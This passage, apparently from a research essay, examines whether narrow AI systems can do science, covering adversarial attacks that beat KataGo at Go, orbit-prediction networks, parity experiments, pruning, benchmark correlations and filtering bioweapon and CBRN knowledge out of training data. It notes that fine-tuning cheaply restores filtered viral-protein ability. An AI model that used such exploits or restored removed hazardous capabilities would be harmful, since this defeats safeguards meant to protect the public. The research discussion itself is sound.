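The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. But the program kept losing to variations that look much the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. They also trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to test whether KataGo's older design was to blame. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes this program as just short of superhuman, but the program also lost consistently to a version of the attack. The most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter certain positions.

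Yudkowsky's rough test of understanding is to try a problem slightly outside the training data. By that test, KataGo's understanding of Go is shallow in places, even though it plays at a superhuman level. Playing millions of games against a frozen copy of a human professional might expose similar weaknesses, but a professional who lost to the ring trick would work out what had happened and soon stop falling for it.

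Even when no opponent is looking for flaws in a narrow model, a scientist may search for them by accident. Suppose a chemist uses a narrow model to rate a billion molecules and keeps the 500 with the highest scores. If the model wildly overrates one molecule in a million, about 1,000 of the billion will be overrated, and they could fill the whole list. Searching for the highest scores therefore tends to turn up the model's mistakes, so narrow systems are safest where someone can easily check their best suggestions.

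### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A narrow system with no obvious blind spots may still have learned less than its accuracy suggests. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides and falling apples.

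They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had never seen, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, which was to give the force on a planet at each moment. By Newton's law that force is

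*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should have picked up the new task quickly.

Its answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues gave it more examples, from 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. They got a different law from each of five samples of solar systems, all nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three left out distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

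The test was a little harsh, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions reveal little about that mass, which is one of the numbers in the formula. But that doesn't explain why distance disappeared. The researchers also found a similar pattern in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they retrained one of these networks to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one, because it had kept track of just enough to predict the next move.

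*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up. When they gave their network 100 past positions, it learned Kepler's method. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two positions, they could read the force with an *R*² of 0.999, but the ellipse less well.

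Predicting an orbit with Newton's law requires only the planet's last two positions, which give its location and velocity. The network given 100 positions had this information too, but it fitted an ellipse, and its predictions were more accurate as a result. Every orbit in the data was an ellipse, so training never penalised the network for learning Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law.

This is evidence against part of Yudkowsky's argument from simplicity. He expected gradient descent to find compact patterns that carry over to other domains, but here it instead found a pattern that works only for orbits. The result also weakens the hope that a narrow network will discover new laws as a by-product of prediction, because Liu and colleagues got Newton's law by building in something physicists already knew. However, both experiments used small networks and simplified data, and a broader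 set of tasks might have made Newton's law worth learning.

Working scientific systems have similar gaps. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered proteins so that a small molecule should no longer bind in its usual pocket, for example by filling the pocket with bulky chemical groups. AlphaFold 3 often still put the molecule there. The same year, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a weather model on data with all strong tropical cyclones removed, and it could not generalise from weaker storms to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there by generalising from other oceans.

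### Abstract puzzles with seven million weights

Unlike Go and weather, which are specialised subjects, Chollet's ARC puzzles are supposed to be general. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, practice on old puzzles should be of limited use.

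Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that was trained without any text. GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the tiny network solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC set and 8% in the harder second set, which was better than several leading language models of the time.

The small network can carry out a long computation by repeating a few simple steps, much as a person does when dividing very large numbers. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes, and then revises the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, correcting earlier mistakes as it goes.

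But its training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, along with many rotated and recoloured copies. The network also receives a code for each puzzle and learns what the code means during training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training, whereas a person can start after looking at three examples. In Chollet's terms, most of the adapting happens during training rather than in the finished network.

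The result still weakens the inference, natural before 2025, that a system scoring 45% on ARC must have fairly general reasoning, since this one can't explain what a grid is. Large general models have since scored far higher, so the puzzles aren't evidence that narrow training reaches a higher level than broad training. Researchers were still working on simpler versions of the design in November 2026 (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026).

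### How much of science does AlphaFold do?

AlphaFold is the narrow system that has mattered most to scientists, so it is the best test of how far such systems can replace scientific thought. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold would do only a small part of the work of inventing nanomachinery, because it can't invent new concepts. Yudkowsky thought deep scientific work also included "figuring out which questions you need to ask".

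Biologists chose the question AlphaFold answers and supplied the concepts, such as amino acids and the folded structure. AlphaFold doesn't decide which protein to study, and it can't detect when a predicted shape contradicts a theory. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes DeepMind's strategy as using AI on "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution opens the way to many other discoveries. People made the important scientific judgement that protein structure was such a problem.

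Biologists' use of AlphaFold partly supports Yudkowsky's view. The nuclear pore is an enormous ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. In 2022, researchers combined AlphaFold's predictions for individual parts with microscope images of the whole pore, which let them model far more of it than before. AlphaFold predicted the structures of the parts, but people chose the problem and used other evidence to fit the parts together.

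A discovery about fertilisation fits his view less well. In 2024, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and their collaborators wanted to know how sperm attach to eggs. They used a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together to test many possible partners for proteins already known to be involved. The predictions pointed to Tmem81, a protein with no established role in fertilisation, and experiments then showed that male fish and mice need it to be fertile. Repeating the same narrow kind of prediction many times had led to a new hypothesis, though people still had to think of the search and understand what its result meant.

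People have also used AlphaFold to help build simple molecular machines. Some bacteria inject proteins into insect cells with a structure like a syringe. In 2023, Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT and the Broad Institute used AlphaFold to redesign the part that recognises the target, so that the syringe would inject proteins into human cells. This falls far short of the nanomachinery Yudkowsky had in mind, because the syringe had already evolved. But it shows that a narrow system can help with engineering as well as prediction when people know which part to change.

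Whether AlphaFold's part is small also depends on whether we measure it by kinds of thinking or by time. If finding structures takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and AlphaFold makes that step almost instantaneous, the project goes about 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is 1.5 times as fast if *f* is a third, and ten times as fast if *f* is 90%. In drug development, where clinical trials take most of the time, *f* might be 5%, and the gain would then be about 5%. To make research as a whole ten times as fast, narrow systems would have to take over steps that now account for 90% of the time, and many of those steps have neither plentiful examples nor a clear score.

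## When does learning a narrow skill need broad training?

Gradient descent can fail to learn a skill from examples of that skill alone, even with plentiful examples and a clear score. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed an artificial task in which this happens. They had noticed that the best AI system in almost any domain is broadly trained, and wanted to know whether developers could build strong specialists instead, which might be cheaper and safer. One obstacle could be that some skills depend on simpler ones. For example, a chemistry student learns to balance equations before planning a synthesis, and a network trained only on finished syntheses might never learn the steps.

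### Learning a task from its parts

In a parity task, a network receives a string of random bits (ones and zeros) and has to determine whether the number of ones among a particular few of them is odd or even. If those few bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is odd. Their positions are the same in every string, but the network has to learn which positions they are.

Michaud and colleagues combined several parity tasks into one. In their main experiment, each string has four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for a subtask, computing the parity of four particular task bits, and no two subtasks use the same bit. When only one control bit is on, the network has to solve that subtask. When all four are on, it has to compute the parity of all 16 bits the subtasks use. This composite task is the narrow skill they wanted the network to learn.

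They first trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of each of the four subtasks and the composite task. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and each had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 128 units. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the composite task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Too few composite examples can't explain the failure, because the composite task made up only a fifth of the mixed training. A network that succeeded after 200 million mixed examples had therefore trained on about 40 million composite examples, while each network that failed on the composite task alone had trained on two billion.

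The number of possible choices explains much of this result. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64 and about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16, roughly 770 million times as many. This would matter less if finding some of the right bits made the answers more accurate, because gradient descent could then improve the choice little by little. But with parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits is still right only half the time, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer whenever it is 1.

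When the training data includes the subtasks, the network has to do four small searches instead of one enormous one. The answer to the composite task is the parity of the four subtask answers, so once the network can solve the subtasks, it only has to learn which of their answers to combine. This last step is easy because four answers have only 16 possible subsets.

The difficulty comes from the method of learning as well as from the task. Someone who knew the answer was a parity could write each example as an equation with 64 unknowns, one for each bit, and solve them with algebra. About 80 examples would almost always be enough. Gradient descent starts without that knowledge and depends on small improvements in the loss, but here the loss barely improves until the network has found all the bits in the parity.

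Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks work out the subtasks in the first hidden layer and combine the answers in the second. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned it at all. Widening that layer until the network had as many weights as the deeper ones didn't help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded. But even the networks with one hidden layer did better than those trained on the composite task alone, although they had no second layer to combine the answers. The subtasks must therefore also help in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify.

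### Breadth or prerequisites?

The training that worked was broad only compared with the composite task. Every example was still a parity problem, and every subtask was part of the target skill. The experiment therefore shows that a network may need practice at a skill's prerequisites, but it gives no reason to think that practice at unrelated skills would help.

Unrelated skills may even slow learning down. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied an earlier version of the task in which no parity problem is part of any other. In their simplified mathematical model, the network has learned a fraction

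*r*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + (1/*r*₀ − 1) e^(−*cpT*))

of a skill after training for a time *T*. Here *r*₀ is the fraction it starts with, *p* is the skill's share of the training examples, and *c* is a constant. The fraction stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to one. They set the constant from the way a real network learned one skill, and the formula then predicted well when a network would learn each of five.

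The other skills enter this formula only through *p*. If a developer adds four unrelated skills in equal amounts, *p* falls from 1 to 1/5, and the original skill takes five times as long to learn. Adding four prerequisites also cuts *p* to 1/5, but in the compositional task, most networks then learned a skill that none had learned without them. The value of broad data therefore depends on how the skills are connected.

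Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, built a theory of language models around such connections. In their theory, skills are arranged in levels, and a model acquires an advanced skill only if it has all of that skill's prerequisites on the level below and has learned at least one relevant concept from its training text. Small gaps in the basics therefore have large effects higher up. Suppose an advanced skill depends on three intermediate skills, each of which depends on three basic ones, and the training data has a 90% chance of teaching each basic skill. The chance that it teaches all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Nayak and Varshney assumed these levels and did not find them inside a model, but the theory shows how a specialist could stall because its training data lacked something basic.

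Whether a scientific system can stay narrow then depends on the prerequisites for science. If a chemistry system needs only arithmetic, atomic structure and a range of simple reactions, its developers can add those to the training data and the system will still be narrow. If it also needs to plan, read English and judge between explanations, they would have to train those abilities too, which are useful almost everywhere. Yudkowsky thinks research requires general abilities like these. The parity networks fit one part of his argument, since a network that solves the composite task by combining subtasks has to contain machinery for the subtasks, but it needs no machinery for parity problems outside the 16 bits.

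Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They note that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text. Networks trained only on proteins or weather have done very well without training on simpler subjects. One likely reason is that most real problems do give partial credit. A weather model that has learned only that storms tend to move east already forecasts better than chance, so gradient descent can build on that. Some narrow training also supplies its own easy examples, as in AlphaZero's self-play, where the first opponents are as weak as the learner.

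Parity is therefore close to a worst case. Some research problems may be similar, such as a 16-step synthesis that yields nothing unless every step is right. A network trained only on whether the final product appeared would get almost no guidance. Chemists avoid the same problem by testing each step separately. When people already know the intermediate steps, they can put them into the training data. That is much harder on an open problem, because finding the right steps is often most of the work.

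### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

Where broad training is unavoidable, developers might still get a narrow system by training a broad one and then removing whatever the narrow task doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own set of units. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, each with three subtasks and a composite. They tried to keep one composite and delete the other.

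Their main method was pruning, which means deleting parts of a network, such as a unit and all its connections. To decide which units to delete, they switched off each unit *g* in turn and measured the change in the average loss *L* on the wanted task:

*s*(*g*) = |*L*(with *g*) − *L*(without *g*)|.

They deleted the lowest-scoring units, then trained the network for another 1,000 steps on the wanted composite to repair the damage. A network can't learn the composite from scratch in 1,000 steps, so one that recovered must have kept some of the machinery for it.

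The two families often shared units. Even after the researchers had pruned a network as far as they could without losing the wanted composite, a little more training often restored part of the unwanted one. In other networks with different random starting weights, pruning removed the unwanted task completely. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills apart, so whether it does depends partly on chance.

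They then added a reward for tidiness. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted composite with a group-sparsity penalty added to the loss:

loss + *λ* Σ √(Σ *w*²).

The inner sum adds the squares of one unit's weights, the outer sum runs over all the units, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A unit with weights 3 and 4 adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the outer sum. The penalty pulls a unit with tiny weights towards zero as strongly as one with large weights, so the weights of a unit that contributes little to the wanted task tend to fall to zero. After applying this penalty, the researchers could prune the parity networks much further, and they could not recover the unwanted composite after any amount of pruning.

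Distillation is another way to get a specialist from a general model. It trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigns to each possible answer. For example, the teacher might assign a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 7% chance of being a 6. The student learns which wrong answers are nearly right, as well as which answer is correct.

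Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on a standard set of handwritten digits, with recognising even digits as the narrow task. Starting from a network that recognised all ten digits, they looked for the smallest specialist that could reach 97% accuracy and counted the training examples it needed. Pruning, with or without the penalty, gave better trade-offs between network size and number of examples than distillation or training from random weights, neither of which could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units.

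The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion weights, and the narrow task was to predict Python code. For a given network size and amount of Python code, pruning Llama and retraining it worked much better than distilling a larger Llama model or training a network from scratch. But this comparison leaves out the computation used to train Llama originally, so pruning mainly helps someone who already has a general model.

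It also made little difference which parts the researchers deleted. Pruning random parts did more damage at first than pruning the parts that seemed least important for Python, but after some retraining the results were about the same. In one pair of runs, the researchers deleted half of the units and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the model pruned by importance returned to Llama's original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301.

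This suggests that Llama doesn't keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of units. However, the test was weaker than it sounds because it relied on estimates. Switching off every part of a large model takes too much computation, so the researchers estimated each part's importance from the gradient. When they checked some of the estimates, the correlation with the true effect was 0.80 for units but only 0.05 for channels, so the channels chosen this way were already close to a random choice.

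They also didn't measure what the pruned language models could do outside Python. A smaller Llama that predicts Python well might have lost its other abilities, or it might still be able to answer questions about Roman history. So although pruning produced a good small model here, we don't know whether that model is narrow.

### Removing one subject

Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge of a single subject from a general model, usually so that models anyone can download lack knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The simplest method is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data. If all abilities depended heavily on one another, this should damage the model's other abilities.

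In most experiments, removing a subject from the training data did little damage to other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text on potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed over 8% of the documents. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed material, scoring no better than chance in one format, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning.

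*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Its scores on ordinary tests didn't drop significantly. When the researchers made the filter too aggressive, the damage was mainly to harmless chemistry and biology.

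Removing a subject from the training data seems to have side effects mostly in neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine by filtering out individual words and word fragments while keeping the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. On medical text, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

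Another approach lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to weights that developers can delete later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer and allowed articles labelled as biology to change only the weights in that part. They switched this part off for some of the other articles so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

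This removed more biology than filtering did, partly because biology that the labels had missed also tended to change the reserved weights once they had begun to specialise. But the model was only as good at general knowledge as an ordinary one trained with about 5% less computing power. In the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science, it did worse than a model trained on data with only biology filtered out, but better than one trained without any of those subjects.

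Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several subjects its own removable module. They scored performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 matches the ordinary model. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.94 on the main topics, 0.95 on the extra topics it kept, and 0.61 on one of the topics they removed. The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

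*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for mixture-of-experts models that have already learned the hazardous subject. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each piece of text. Training on text about the hazardous subject changes only a designated set of experts. The original experts are trained on general text with the designated ones switched off, so that the original experts' hazardous knowledge decays.

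Larger models seem to separate subjects more cleanly. Rathi and Radford found that filtering did proportionally more damage to medical ability as their models grew. Roland and colleagues, who saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement comes from facts found only in virology papers. If they are right, a model's knowledge becomes more specialised as it improves, which would make narrow ability easier to isolate.

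*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that are much closer to the imagined chemistry system. They learn from protein sequences rather than text, by filling in missing amino acids. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on unfiltered data and others on data with all viral proteins removed. One test scored how well the models' predicted ranking of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. On other proteins, the rises were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

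So the filtered models got about 36% of the improvement on viral proteins without having seen any, presumably because all proteins obey the same chemistry. The rest depended on viral data. Training the models on viral proteins afterwards could restore the missing ability. In every case this took less than half a percent of the original training computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each amino acid. A model that has already learned about proteins in general can evidently learn a new group of them quickly, which makes it somewhat general within its own domain.

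All these experiments remove one subject and keep the rest, so they don't show whether a model could learn one science without the rest. One subject can depend on another without the reverse being true. In the parity experiment, a network needs the four subtasks to learn the composite task, but it can learn the subtasks without the composite. Medicine and virology are advanced subjects that few others depend on, so a model can lose them with little effect on the rest. Removing arithmetic or basic grammar would probably do much wider damage. To find out whether a network can learn chemistry alone, researchers would have to remove nearly everything else and measure how good its chemistry became.

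Removing a subject's facts from the training data also doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability to reason about it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions based on biology papers, along with the paper summaries that contained the answers. The models had read little about such topics in training, but they did well by applying a general skill, finding an answer in a passage.

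### Many circuits or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities for what a general model is. It might be a large collection of circuits, groups of units that work together on a specific kind of task, and seem general because it has so many of them. Developers should then be able, at least in principle, to build a strong specialist by transferring only the circuits it needs. Or the model's intelligence might come from "a single unified algorithm" that it applies to everything. A specialist without that algorithm would be weak, so it might be very hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

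The experiments offer some support for both pictures, which resemble Ngo's and Yudkowsky's positions. Medicine and virology are easy to remove, and much of the improvement on a subject comes from its own data. Both findings fit the picture of a model as a collection of circuits. The filtered models' success with unfamiliar biology papers fits the picture of shared machinery. The random pruning results favour neither picture, because one unit can take part in many circuits, so Python and cookery could use completely different circuits and still be impossible to separate by deleting units.

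A model could also combine separate facts and habits for each subject with a smaller set of general methods for using them. In that case, the more of those general methods a science required, the less narrow a system for that science could be.

Even a single algorithm wouldn't rule out every kind of specialist. Developers could remove all of a model's knowledge except chemistry and leave the algorithm in place. The model would fail most tests outside chemistry, but it could still learn other subjects quickly.

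## Do the abilities of language models rise and fall together?

If a language model applies a single algorithm to everything, a better algorithm should improve all its abilities, so models that are good at mathematics should also be good at law, programming and chemistry. If a model is instead a collection of separate circuits, one model could be strong at mathematics and another at law. Researchers can look for these patterns in test scores without examining the inside of any model.

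Language models' scores on different benchmarks (standard tests for AI) mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

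### From a table of scores to a general factor

To look for a general factor, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The tests use different scales, so the researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread, of 1. With five tests, the total variance is 5. The researcher then finds the weighted combination of the five columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The first eigenvalue can range from 1 (20% of the total), if the tests are uncorrelated, to 5 (100%), if they are perfectly correlated.

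*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, so the first component accounted for 4.50 / 5 = 90% of the variance. The second accounted for about 7%. All five tests had nearly the same weight in the first component, so a model's score on this general factor is close to its average score on the five tests.

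When the weights are nearly equal, there is a handy approximation for the first eigenvalue:

*λ*₁ ≈ 1 + (*K* − 1) *r̄*,

where *K* is the number of tests and *r̄* is the average correlation between them. An eigenvalue of 4.50 on five tests therefore needs an average correlation of about 0.875. Krakauer gives 0.82, which would make the share about 86%. That average seems to come from a different set of eight tests.

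He also reports that the lowest of 28 correlations between tests is 0.42, but those 28 pairs leave out a harder version of the knowledge test. Elsewhere he reports a correlation of only 0.04 between that version and the programming test, so scores rise and fall together less consistently than the 28 pairs suggest.

### What larger collections show

The best-known earlier result is from David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024). They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They found that the models' scores on 12 tests fitted a general factor that influenced every test, together with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had first tried to sort the tests into the kinds of ability that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such division fitted the data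 acceptably. On average, a test's correlation with the general factor was 0.81. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, about 66%.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

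Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected a much wider range of tests. Their table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the cells contain a score, so they also analyzed smaller blocks of the table with no gaps. In those blocks, the first component explained 78% to 90% of the variance. In the whole table, with the gaps filled by estimates, all 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first component. The second component separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

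They also tested the pattern by using it to predict scores, which is more convincing than reporting a percentage of variance explained. They hid half of a model's known scores and estimated them from its other scores and the results of other models. The median error was 4.6 points on tests that mostly run from 0 to 100. With five well-chosen benchmarks, they could estimate the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Someone who knows how a new model did on a few tests can usually guess its other scores fairly well, although the median error doesn't show how large the worst misses are.

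Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, show a similar pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance among eight models that all used the same harness, the software through which a model acts. When the harness varied too, the share fell to 67.1%. Some of the apparent difference in ability between two agents therefore comes from the software around the model.

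| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, one block | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, another block | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different statistical methods, models and tests. *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements over the number of factors mainly to changes in the models being compared and to sets of tests that are too narrow.

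Even a narrow set of tests can produce a high share. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The level of detail also matters. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses one coding benchmark task by task and finds about eight independent ways in which 134 agents differ. Most studies average a benchmark like this into a single score before analysing it, which hides such differences.

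### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer thinks the general factor has peaked. He divided models by release date and repeated his analysis on four of the five tests, leaving out graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven from the following six months. Its share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. He attributes the fall to companies specialising their models, which they had previously improved mainly by making them larger.

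The 64% rests on only four models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that a sample of *n* models can reveal at most *n* − 1 dimensions, so four models can show no more than three. Krakauer also could not apply his usual check, which compares each eigenvalue with those that arise by chance when the scores are shuffled. In every larger group where he could apply it, only the first factor passed. When he pooled models from all the periods, the first component's share stayed above 90%. His better evidence for a decline is that the share calculated from all five tests fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, which had seven models each.

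Such a fall could also occur without specialisation if models' scores have little room to differ. By late 2024, the best models were close to full marks on some of the older tests. Suppose four tests measure the same ability, but chance effects give each score an error of about 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, any two tests will correlate at 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92, and the first component will account for 94% of the variance. If the true scores of later models have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%, even though no model has specialised. An error of 3 points is realistic, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that scores can change by one to three points when a model repeats a test.

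Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others. After he removed the general factor from the scores on the five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the general factor produces negative correlations by itself. Because that factor is nearly a plain average, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. If the remainders vary equally across the five tests, their average correlation must be about −0.25, which is close to what he found.

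Among the remainders, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school word problems with programming. Models therefore have profiles of strengths, but being good at one group doesn't make them bad at the other. When Krakauer removed only the tendency of scores to rise over time, all ten correlations were positive, including one of 0.47 between school word problems and graduate-level science.

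### Agreement without a general ability

If a school gave the same tests to pupils aged five to fifteen, their scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would all correlate, because older children are better at all three. Similarly, the newest language models are better than their predecessors at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models span many years. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of his five tests. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only some of the correlation.

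*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which included spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Tests of the same ability should correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities. If two mathematics tests correlate no more with each other than with a history quiz, there is no evidence that they measure anything specifically mathematical. By this standard, Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them show some separate abilities, but not very distinct ones.

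Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for the number of weights in a model. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size predicted about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built size into the analysis and rescaled the scores so that gaps near the top and bottom of each test counted for more. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance and a third with 14%.

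This result is weaker evidence against a general factor than it first appears. Kearns also analyzed the rescaled scores without including model size, and the three largest factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) as when size was included. Most of the change therefore came from the rescaling. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so they can still rise together. A more direct check was to predict each model's scores from its size and see whether the errors correlated. Removing the effect of size this way lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which means models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many things together.

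Treating size and age as alternatives to general ability is also a problem. A larger model might be better at everything because it has learned better general methods, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Controlling for size would then remove part of the ability the researchers were trying to detect. They can't determine what the extra weights do from the correlation between size and test scores alone.

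Even the agreement that remains after such corrections might not come from a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early in the twentieth century that a general factor can appear when tests draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills. Suppose there are 100 skills, and each test depends on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With five tests, the first component will account for about (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though this example includes no general ability.

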